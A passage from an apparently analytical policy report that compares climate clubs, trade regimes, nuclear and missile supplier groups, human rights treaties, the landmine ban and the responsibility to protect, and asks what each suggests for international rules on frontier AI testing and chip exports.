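Bringing in the worst polluter makes states 2 to 4 cut their pollution more. The polluter's own cuts make the treaty more valuable to those states, so state 1 can demand larger cuts from them without driving them away.

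But state 5 would be better off if the others signed without it. Gilligan rules out that outcome by assuming that the treaty fails unless every invited state accepts, and admits that this is a limitation. The model is therefore a strong reply to the claim by Downs and colleagues that reluctant members dilute a rule, but it doesn't address Barrett's case, in which reluctant states never join.

The historical evidence is mixed. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 percent of the world's market economies. According to Gilligan, the core members didn't exclude anyone for being too protectionist, and India, one of the most protectionist countries, was an early member. However, European states planning a single currency, which required them to share one monetary policy, argued about breadth and depth and set strict conditions for entry.

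*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* suggests that a regime may become less able to promote cooperation as it admits more members, even if it loses nothing by starting broad. The paper investigates this possibility in the GATT and the World Trade Organization, where members decide by consensus.

The power of the leading state may matter as much as the number of members. In a model by Stone, Slantchev and London, a very powerful leader forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a weaker leader forms a broader and shallower one. If that is right, some small agreements may be deep because a powerful state organised them, and limiting another agreement's membership wouldn't necessarily make it deeper.

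### Joining is not the same as consenting

Gruber (2000) argues in *Ruling the World* that a state can join an arrangement voluntarily and still be worse off than before it existed, although many accounts of cooperation treat voluntary membership as evidence that every member benefits. Some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can set up an arrangement and benefit from it whether or not others take part. Doing so may remove the status quo that other states preferred, leaving them to choose between joining and being left behind.

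Gruber (1999), in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, applies this to the European Monetary System, which linked members' exchange rates. France and Germany could create it on their own and benefited most from it. In his account, Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred the earlier floating rates, but joined because floating was no longer realistic. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomes this insight into why states join institutions but disputes Gruber's explanation of why institutions have multiplied.

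Nordhaus's climate club has some of this power, since its tariffs deny outsiders the old terms of trade. In most of the simulations, countries did better than they would have without cooperation, because the climate was more stable. But they did worse in 12 percent of cases, mostly in South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies use a lot of carbon. A government in that position might join and be counted as a successful case of diffusion, then leave or help build an alternative as soon as it could.

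### Which assumptions hold for AI?

The argument about bargaining costs fits frontier AI well, because so few states host the developers. Gilligan's reply also fits, because a country with no frontier developer could promise to report serious incidents or protect its data centres, and admitting it on those terms wouldn't require the United States to test its models less. The single-rule example is more relevant where governments want to accept one another's test results, because that requires a common standard.

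AI clubs rarely vote on amendments. The G7 and the OECD work by consensus, which should protect a strict text as the veto does in the ten-state example. But most of their AI agreements are not legally binding, so a member that can't get the text weakened can ignore it or promote a weaker one elsewhere.

Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club are harder to meet. Members must share a benefit, each must gain more than it gives up, they must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at little loss to themselves, and no member should want to leave. Safer frontier models would be a shared benefit. It is less clear whether each member would gain, because a country with a leading developer might lose time while its rivals caught up.

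Penalties are also a problem. A club that included the United States and Taiwan could threaten to withhold advanced chips, but its members would lose money by refusing to sell them, unlike a modest tariff, which benefits the country that imposes it, so they would be tempted to make exceptions. The threat would also have little effect on a country they had already stopped supplying.

Free-riding could be milder than in the climate models, because developers would do some testing without any agreement, if only to reassure customers. It could also be worse, because an AI developer outside a safety club might speed up when members slowed down in order to win their customers, whereas a polluter outside a climate club usually has no need to pollute more when members pollute less. Gilligan's model excludes this response, though Gilligan notes that other assumptions about what states want could produce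 it.

The most important difference between carbon emissions and AI may be how the harm accumulates. Nordhaus assumes that each additional ton of carbon does about the same damage, so a club that covers most emissions achieves most of the possible benefit. Some AI harms, such as fraud, may accumulate in a similar way. But if a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, a club that covered nine out of ten developers might leave much of the danger in place. Nordhaus's model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he warns could make coalitions unstable.

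So much depends on which states stay outside. The United States might have go-it-alone power over countries that rely on American models, and those countries could accept its rules without liking them. It would have far less power over China, which has its own developers and could carry on as before. A club without the United States would be weaker still. Kahler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) amid rivalry and defection among the major powers, expects any new international order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and campaigners. But middle powers have almost no frontier developers of their own, so even a very strict testing rule would depend on foreign companies wanting access to their markets.

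## What do nuclear and missile controls show about rules made by supplier groups?

Countries that supply a dangerous technology have more bargaining power than countries that only buy it, because they can refuse to sell. Nuclear and missile export controls are the longest-running example of suppliers using that power to make rules for others. Governments have also tried to control these technologies through a treaty open to every state, a voluntary code and a Security Council order, so the different approaches can be compared for roughly the same danger.

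| Rule | Who wrote it | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union, with changes won by others | 191 parties |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, 1975 | Seven exporting states | 48 states |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | The G7 countries | 35 states |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Members of the missile regime, then open conferences | 145 states |
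| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | The five permanent members, then the full Council | Binding on every UN member |

### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets different rules for two groups of members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they may share in peaceful nuclear technology.

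The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to an 18-nation committee in Geneva in August 1967. The other states couldn't remove the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but they moved the duty to negotiate disarmament from the preamble into the body of the treaty and secured a 25-year term instead of a permanent one. The NPT was therefore closer to a text drafted by two states, amended and then opened to all, than to one negotiated by all states from the start.

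The Non-Proliferation Treaty spread because the superpowers pressed their allies to join, suppliers preferred customers who had signed, and governments gained some assurance about their neighbours. Even so, France and China stayed out until 1992, although they could have joined as nuclear powers. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts the current total at 191 parties. That includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since tested nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only these four would have to disarm to comply.

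How much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty demands varies by member. A country with no nuclear industry gave up very little by signing, while South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991. The five recognised nuclear powers accepted a duty to negotiate disarmament, but with no deadline and no inspectors. India refused to sign because it considered this division between the five and everyone else discriminatory. Its objection to the treaty's content is hard to separate from an objection to who wrote it, because the states that drafted the treaty had written an exception for themselves.

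In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. In return, the states without nuclear weapons obtained a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which had been their best source of leverage.

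NPT review conferences need consensus, and none has agreed on a substantive document since 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which had been part of the deal for the 1995 extension. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

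Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that the conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account of the last day in New York, finds a deeper problem in the draft itself, which had been cut so often that many of the treaty's usual supporters no longer cared about it. According to the United Nations account, the cuts included criticism of growing arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely. An early draft had also mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, the subject of the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, but the final version left this out, and the conference still did not reach agreement.

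Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the conference that the treaty's obligations still stand. Elbahtimy thinks this kind of reassurance hides how much political authority the treaty has lost. The record so far supports both views. Three failures in a row have not set off a wave of withdrawals, and IAEA inspections don't depend on a conference document. But the members can no longer agree on how to apply the 1968 text to dangers its drafters didn't foresee.

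### The suppliers' club

The NPT required inspections of exported nuclear materials and equipment, but it didn't cover technology such as designs and know-how. A group of exporters chaired by the Swiss academic Claude Zangger drew up a "trigger list" of goods that buyers could import only if they accepted inspections. The list also left out technology, and France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, did not belong to the group. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and heavy water from the United States.

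The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that US officials offered Kissinger, then secretary of state, a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began meeting in London in 1975, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but the Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls its inclusion a foregone conclusion. The two superpowers cooperated to limit who else could build a bomb despite their Cold War rivalry.

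France was harder to recruit. Its diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or being isolated within it. Washington needed France because Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without it, so Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. The resulting non-binding guidelines reflected what the least willing member would accept. They called for "restraint" in selling the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, but did not require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities and not just the imported ones. George Vest, a State Department official who worked on the project, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but couldn't stop a country from developing the technology itself.

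This history does not fit the theory of sequential admission, in which the keenest states set a strict rule that later members may weaken. The NSG's founders chose one another for what they could sell, since any supplier left outside could undercut the rest. They began with a weak rule and stopped meeting in 1978. The group met again, admitted more members and adopted full-scope safeguards only after the Gulf War, when Western governments discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had gone. That shock seems to have affected the rule's strictness more than the number of members did.

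The group now has 48 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Its rules reach buyers through mild coercion, because a country that wants a reactor must accept the seller's conditions. The rules have also spread to sellers outside the group. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes the guidelines as the global standard for nuclear export control, which many governments follow without being members. Those governments have no vote on the rules. Developing countries have long complained that the suppliers ration technology that the NPT promised to share, much as the French had predicted before the first meeting.

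In September 2008 the group, by then 45 states, exempted India from full-scope safeguards. The United States wanted to sell reactors to India and pressed hard for the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption, but all gave way. In the previous section's ten-state example, giving every member a veto protected a strict rule. The Indian case suggests that a veto is less useful to a small state when the most powerful member wants the rule changed.

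Supporters of the exemption argued that India had not spread nuclear technology and would open more of its civilian reactors to inspection. Critics replied that India, whose nuclear test had prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now had the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without its duties. The National Security Archive writes that the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

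India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. China, a member since 2004, has opposed admitting India, arguing that the group must first agree on general terms for states outside the NPT. China's rivalry with India would explain its position equally well, particularly as China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. India says it follows the group's guidelines, so the dispute is over who may write the rules rather than what they require.

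### From 35 missile exporters to 145 subscribers

The G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. It mainly covers missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Under its guidelines, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these missiles and never export the factories to make them. Each government still makes its own final export decisions, and the guidelines set no penalty for bad ones.

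That freedom has made the rule easy to loosen. In 2020 the United States began treating some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive, in part to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2025 President Biden told agencies to be more flexible about exports to certain trusted partners, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. In both cases the regime's controls became weaker, although it admitted no new members and did not change its guidelines.

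A supplier group has little influence over suppliers outside it. The MTCR grew to 35 members, including Russia and, from 2016, India. China applied in 2004, but the members did not agree to admit it. North Korea, Iran and Pakistan also remained outside, and North Korea sold missiles to the other two.

Members of the regime therefore drafted a code that any state could join, and discussed it with other states at conferences in 2002. The resulting Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation has four times as many members as the regime, but its commitments are different and mostly easier to meet.

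| | MTCR | Hague Code |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 | 145 |
| Conduct covered | Exports of missiles, drones, rockets and parts | Members' own missiles and launches |
| Main commitment | Refuse nearly all exports of the most capable systems | Declare policies every year and give notice before each launch |
| Limit on members' own arsenals | None | "Maximum possible restraint" |
| Precision | Numerical thresholds for range and payload | No deadline for notices, no firm definition of the missiles covered |

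For a state without missiles or rockets, the Code involves little more than filing an annual form. Of the 145 subscribers, 101 joined in 2002, the year it opened, and only 15 have joined since the start of 2010, according to nonproliferation.eu, a research website that tracks the Code. Of those 15, only India has long-range missiles. China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria have stayed out, as has Brazil, although it belongs to the MTCR.

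The Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) is a useful test of the idea that a norm reaches a tipping point once a third of states have adopted it. More than half of the world's states subscribed within weeks, yet most of the missile powers still outside did not follow. Many governments also endorsed the Code without joining. *Key documents about the HCoC* (2021), from nonproliferation.eu, records a 2020 General Assembly vote in which 176 states supported the Code and one opposed it. At least 35 of the supporters had not subscribed.

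China's position became clearer in the summer of 2026, when it fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. It warned several countries in advance, but the United States complained that the notice came only hours before the test and gave few details. The following month the United States and 40 other subscribers to the Code called for at least 24 hours' notice. According to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and said that China was not bound by the Code or by its own voluntary notices.

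Yet China has an agreement with Russia to exchange launch notices, and Pakistan has one with India, so neither can object in principle to giving notice. They may resent a code that Western exporters began, which would be a legitimacy backlash, or they may prefer a deal that requires a particular neighbour to give them the same information. If they prefer such a deal, a more inclusive drafting process would not have brought them in.

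### Fifteen states legislate for the rest

In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that had sold nuclear technology abroad. Neither the NPT nor the export clubs dealt properly with private traffickers. The five permanent members of the Security Council negotiated a draft resolution among themselves for months before showing it to the ten elected members. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted it as Resolution 1540. It requires every state to ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to secure the relevant materials, and to control exports. Because the Council acted under its enforcement powers, no government had to ratify the resolution.

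Critics objected mainly to the procedure. India, which had no seat on the Council, declared that it would not accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament. Pakistan, a Council member, argued that fifteen states should not legislate for the world, but then voted in favour. Hardly anyone defended the right of private groups to own such weapons. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of states objecting more to who made the rules than to what the rules required. The resistance did not last. Pakistan passed an export control law that September, and India passed a law against trafficking in these weapons in 2005. Both had other motives. Pakistan needed to repair the damage from the Khan affair, and India wanted nuclear trade with the United States.

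The Council set up a committee to monitor the resolution, initially for two years, and has repeatedly extended its mandate, most recently to 2032. By 2016, 176 of the UN's 193 members had sent the committee at least one report on their measures. Reports are weak evidence of compliance, though, because a government can list a law that no customs officer applies. The committee can arrange help for states that lack the means to comply, but it doesn't punish them.

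Resolution 1540 orders states to have "appropriate" and "effective" export controls but does not list the goods to control. Reitmann notes that governments outside the NSG use its guidelines partly to meet this obligation. The Security Council's order has therefore helped rules written by 48 suppliers shape the law of countries outside the group. Some of those countries might have copied the lists anyway to reassure their trading partners.

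### What differs for AI

Nuclear controls are possible because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be weighed. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon, and organises its inspections around such quantities. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original and a developer cannot recall once it is published. A supplier group that restricted the export of models would fail as soon as a member or a capable outsider released a comparable model for download.

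Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material in AI. They are scarce, physical and made by very few companies, so a group of chip suppliers could be even smaller than the seven states that met in London. But the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model is not fixed, because better training methods keep reducing it. The same chips can also serve a hospital or train a model for cyberattacks, and a customer can rent chips located in another country without importing any.

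AI shocks may also be harder to recognise. India's explosion, Iraq's hidden programme and the Khan network each persuaded suppliers or the Council to tighten the rules, and governments broadly agreed about what had gone wrong. When an AI system causes harm, governments may disagree about whether the model, its developer or its user was at fault, and whether it will happen again.

One apparent advantage of the Security Council route for AI is that the United States and China, the two critical states for frontier models, are both permanent members. If they agreed on a rule, they might be able to extend it to all other states at once. But either could veto a rule it disliked, and Resolution 1540 suggests that a rule they did accept might demand little of the permanent members, since it asked them to police private traffickers but did not restrict their own weapons.

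Denying countries advanced chips would probably cause more resentment than denying them nuclear technology did. There are other ways to generate electricity without a reactor, but advanced chips have few substitutes, and a country that can't buy them could lose ground in medicine, science and industry as well as in weapons. It would have a strong reason to make its own, as India did with reactors after most foreign suppliers cut it off in 1974. By the time the NSG granted the exemption, India had been designing and building reactors for decades.

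## What do human rights and humanitarian rules show about adoption and resistance?

Nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell to a country that rejects their rules, but human rights law has no similar means of enforcement, because a government that tortures its own citizens does no direct harm to other states and gives them little reason to punish it. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) therefore treats these treaties as a hard test of whether international law changes behaviour. States have joined them in large numbers anyway. By 2001, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 191 parties and the Convention against Torture had 124. Most AI texts resemble these treaties more than nuclear controls, since nearly any government can sign them and hardly anyone can enforce them.

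### Does ratifying a treaty change anything?

Hathaway collected data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that hadn't, but the gap was small. In a shorter essay for the *Wilson Quarterly*, Hathaway wrote that the two groups' torture records were on average almost impossible to tell apart.

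That comparison can't separate a treaty's influence from that of wealth, war or democracy, so Hathaway also estimated whether ratifiers did better than such conditions would predict. For most of the treaties open to all states, she found no detectable difference. The exceptions were the treaties on genocide and torture, whose ratifiers did worse, though each result held in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among the most democratic countries, however, ratifiers tended to do better than expected on genocide, civil liberties and women in parliament, but worse on torture.

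In Hathaway's data, regional treaties were more likely than universal ones to be associated with worse conduct than expected. In countries that were party to the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty, trials were less fair than the model predicted. For regional treaties, Hathaway compared ratifiers only with other members of the same regional organisation, so the samples were small. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a small group's members follow its rules.

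Hathaway suggests that governments earn credit for ratifying human rights treaties, which can relieve the pressure on them to change. This works only where outsiders can't easily check whether governments comply. Hathaway contrasts these treaties with an International Monetary Fund rule on currency restrictions, where information about compliance is readily available and membership does seem to change conduct.

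In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) reached a similar conclusion about ratification. They scored 153 states from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale covering political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN treaties each had ratified. States that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, even after controlling for past repression, wealth, population and democracy. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses became extreme in 1994 and 1995. But states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive.

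States whose citizens belonged to more international organisations treated people better. In the main model, about 230 extra memberships would offset the worse treatment associated with one extra treaty, and the average country had 495 memberships. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign treaties without meaning it and activists then use the signature against them.

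In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons is more optimistic. The book models why governments ratify, using factors such as their legal tradition and what their neighbours have done, and then estimates what ratification changed. It also includes case studies, among them Chile and Israel on torture and Japan and Colombia on women's rights. Simmons finds that ratification improves practice on average, especially in the large group of countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People in stable democracies mostly have the rights already, and people in stable autocracies can't organise or sue. In the countries in between, a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to demand what their government has promised.

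### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they handle ratification differently. If a government criticised for torture ratifies a treaty to calm its critics, ratification and torture will appear together even if the treaty does no harm. Hathaway argues in a later article, *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, that undemocratic states with poor records have no particular reason to stay out, because nobody at home can enforce the treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui admit that they can't tell whether ratification worsens repression or whether the ratifiers were already getting worse. Simmons tries to deal with this problem, but has to assume that legal tradition and the neighbours' choices affect a country's conduct only by affecting whether it ratifies. That is doubtful, since a neighbour's example might change police practice directly.

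Averages can also hide opposite effects in different countries. Suppose 100 countries ratify a treaty. Conduct improves by half a point on a five-point scale in 40 unstable countries, worsens by half a point in 30 dictatorships, and stays the same in 30 stable democracies. The average gain is 0.05 points, which a statistical study could easily miss, although the treaty has done a lot of good in 40 countries.

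The scores come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse score. If so, treaties would look harmful even if they had no effect, because ratifications rose over the same period. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's results are compatible with this explanation. When they allowed for changes affecting all countries in a given year, the link between treaties and repression shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant, while the benefit of international organisations remained.

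The pessimistic studies are therefore a good reason not to count ratifications as success, but weak evidence that ratifying makes governments behave worse. In all three, the treaty's value depends heavily on who inside the country can use it.

### How a signature becomes a weapon

The "spiral model" explains how that use might work over time. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink set it out in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), with case studies of eleven countries. Domestic critics who can't influence their own government pass information to organisations abroad, which persuade other governments to apply pressure. This pressure gives the critics more freedom to act, which they use to demand more. Chile under Augusto Pinochet fits the model's five phases fairly well.

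| Phase | What the government does | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Silences opponents, who struggle to get information out | Mass arrests and killings after the 1973 coup |
| Denial | Rejects foreign criticism as interference | Dismisses UN criticism while church lawyers document disappearances |
| Tactical concessions | Makes small changes to reduce pressure | Replaces its most notorious secret police agency in 1977 |
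| Prescriptive status | Accepts the norm as valid, in treaties and law | Ratifies the Convention against Torture in 1988 |
| Rule-consistent behaviour | Mostly follows the norm | Elected governments after 1990 end systematic torture |

Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988 under Pinochet, who presumably did not expect it to matter much. In 1999, while he was under arrest in London, Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after the convention had come to bind Chile, Spain and Britain in late 1988.

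Non-binding promises can work the same way. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet bloc accepted language on human rights in exchange for recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to monitor whether their governments kept their word. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite Daniel Thomas's research on Helsinki as an earlier version of their own argument, because activists used the governments' commitment even though it was empty. So soft law on AI may be useful even if no court can enforce it.

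But the spiral can stop at any phase. In a 2013 sequel, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink conceded that they had paid too little attention to the step from commitment to compliance. Compliance is less likely when a government doesn't control its own territory, or is too powerful to care much about foreign pressure. The second condition matters for AI because few outsiders can put much pressure on the United States or China.

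AI safety also lacks an obvious equivalent of the families of the disappeared, who knew that somebody had wronged them and would not give up. People never find out that a pre-release test saved them from a cyberattack. The most likely substitutes are developers' own employees, outside testers, journalists, and people who have already suffered harm, such as the victims of sexual deepfakes. Many of them need access to a company's information to show that it broke a promise.

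### A treaty for the willing

Anti-personnel landmines went on killing farmers and children long after wars ended, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines brought together groups that treated the wounded and cleared the fields. By the mid-1990s the campaign's main obstacle was that governments were discussing mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every state had to agree. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the states that used mines most would not accept a ban, so the talks produced only modest limits.

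In October 1996 Canada invited 50 states and 24 observers to a conference in Ottawa on banning anti-personnel landmines. The foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a treaty, although nobody had yet negotiated one. Austria drafted a text, and the sponsors asked governments to endorse the aim of a total ban before joining the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes there, so no single country could force the others to accept a weaker text. The United States joined the process late and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before the ban took full effect, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

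This was a club-first strategy with an unusual entry test. Any state that accepted the ban could join, whatever its wealth, alliances or power. This let the founders write a strict rule, as in the sequential model of Downs and colleagues, without looking like a cartel. The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines "under any circumstances". It allows no reservations, and members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten.

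In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in two days. It entered into force in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty, and had 166 parties by 2025. Global Rift, drawing on the ban campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. By the measures used for AI norms, the treaty had breadth and a good deal of depth.

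The United States, China and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and neither did India, Pakistan or either Korea. The norm still seems to have influenced some of them. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States stopped producing new mines, used them only in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and became the largest funder of mine clearance. It transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. The United States may have found mines less useful than it once did, but its presidents also kept reconsidering whether to join, which suggests the ban mattered to them.

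### Leaving while still at peace

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put the mine ban under much greater strain. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Lebanon has since joined, so the number of member states has fallen only from 166 to 162.

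That small drop understates the damage. Landlocked or peaceful states give up little by keeping the ban. These five all border Russia, which uses mines extensively, so they would be among the members most likely to want them. Finland and Poland had hesitated for years and joined only in 2012, when the risk of war seemed low. Their departure suggests that keeping the ban meant giving up much more after 2022 than it had when they joined.

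The treaty's exit rules may have hastened their decision. A member that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to hold during war, but the rule means that a government that fears invasion has to leave before the fighting starts. Ukraine, already at war, couldn't leave, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful. A speaker at the report's launch, recorded in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), said that the five could lawfully withdraw because they were at peace, but that no member may exempt itself during a war.

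The remaining members reacted mildly. At their meeting in December 2025, they expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension. Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording about the withdrawals was too weak. The norm also weakened among states outside the treaty. In the week of the meeting, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use some banned mines anywhere in the world.

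The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has not collapsed. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as governments whose forces recently used these mines, and only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. But mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, and Myanmar, a non-member, had the most casualties. The ban protected many people, but it did not much protect those who lived where governments unwilling to accept it were fighting.

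### The responsibility to protect

The great powers did take part in the responsibility to protect. The norm came out of two opposite failures. The world had done little to stop the Rwandan genocide of 1994, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's permission. Canada then set up a commission of twelve experts, led by the Australian Gareth Evans and the Algerian Mohamed Sahnoun. In its 2001 report, the commission argued that a sovereign state has a duty to protect its people, and that if it can't or won't, the duty passes to other states.

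The commission also said that outsiders should use force only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, and only with the right intention, as a last resort, in proportion to the threat, and with a reasonable chance of success. It asked the Council's permanent members not to veto action against atrocities unless their own vital interests were at stake.

At the 2005 World Summit every UN member endorsed a revised version of the principle. It covered only genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and left out the tests for using force and the request about vetoes. Governments agreed to act only through the Security Council and "on a case-by-case basis". This weakened the principle, because it committed no one to any particular action. It also reassured states that feared another Kosovo, because the new version didn't support intervention without the Council.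 The principle was not simply a Western idea, since the African Union's founding act of 2000 already allowed the union to intervene in a member state against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. Ten members voted in favour, including South Africa, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Gaddafi, whom they killed that October. Defenders of the campaign said civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi kept attacking them. Critics said NATO had treated a mandate to protect civilians as permission to change a government. They could not easily stop the campaign, because ending the mandate early required a new resolution, which Britain, France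 or the United States could veto.

That same month, Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning Syria's repression, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as the reason. Russia also had a naval base in Syria and sold it arms, so it might have vetoed the resolution anyway. The effect of the Libyan precedent is easier to see in the abstentions of Brazil, India and South Africa, which had less at stake in Syria.

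### Brazil's counter-proposal

In November 2011 Brazil circulated a paper at the UN on "responsibility while protecting". It accepted the 2005 principle of the responsibility to protect and proposed conditions for carrying it out. Under these conditions, states should exhaust peaceful means first, and force should do less harm than it prevents. Those using force should stay within the Security Council's mandate, and the Council should monitor how they interpret that mandate and hold them to account.

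Western governments objected that a fixed sequence of steps would delay urgent action. Brazil softened that requirement in 2012 and then largely stopped promoting the proposal. No formal monitoring procedure followed. The proposal was closer to localisation than to rejection. Much of Brazil's paper resembled the commission's original tests, and Evans himself welcomed its main ideas, although some critics suspected Brazil of wanting to make intervention impossible.

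The responsibility to protect still has formal support, and in 2021 the General Assembly voted by 115 to 15, with 28 abstentions, to discuss it every year. But since the 2011 intervention in Libya, the Security Council has not authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government. Universal endorsement in 2005 gave the norm legitimacy, but that legitimacy depended on other states trusting the few with the military power to apply it, and much of that trust was lost after the disputed use of force in Libya.

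### What made the difference

These norms concern very different dangers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one feature, but some contrasts are still useful.

| | Human rights treaties | Landmine ban | Responsibility to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic supporters | Strong in some countries, suppressed in others | Campaigners and survivors, but weaker influence near Russia | Few inside the states that would intervene |
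| Clarity of a violation | Varies by right | High | Low |
| Most affected powers | Most joined, many without complying | The largest stayed out | All endorsed it |
| Control over application | National courts, weak UN committees | The same rule for every member | Security Council and the states using force |

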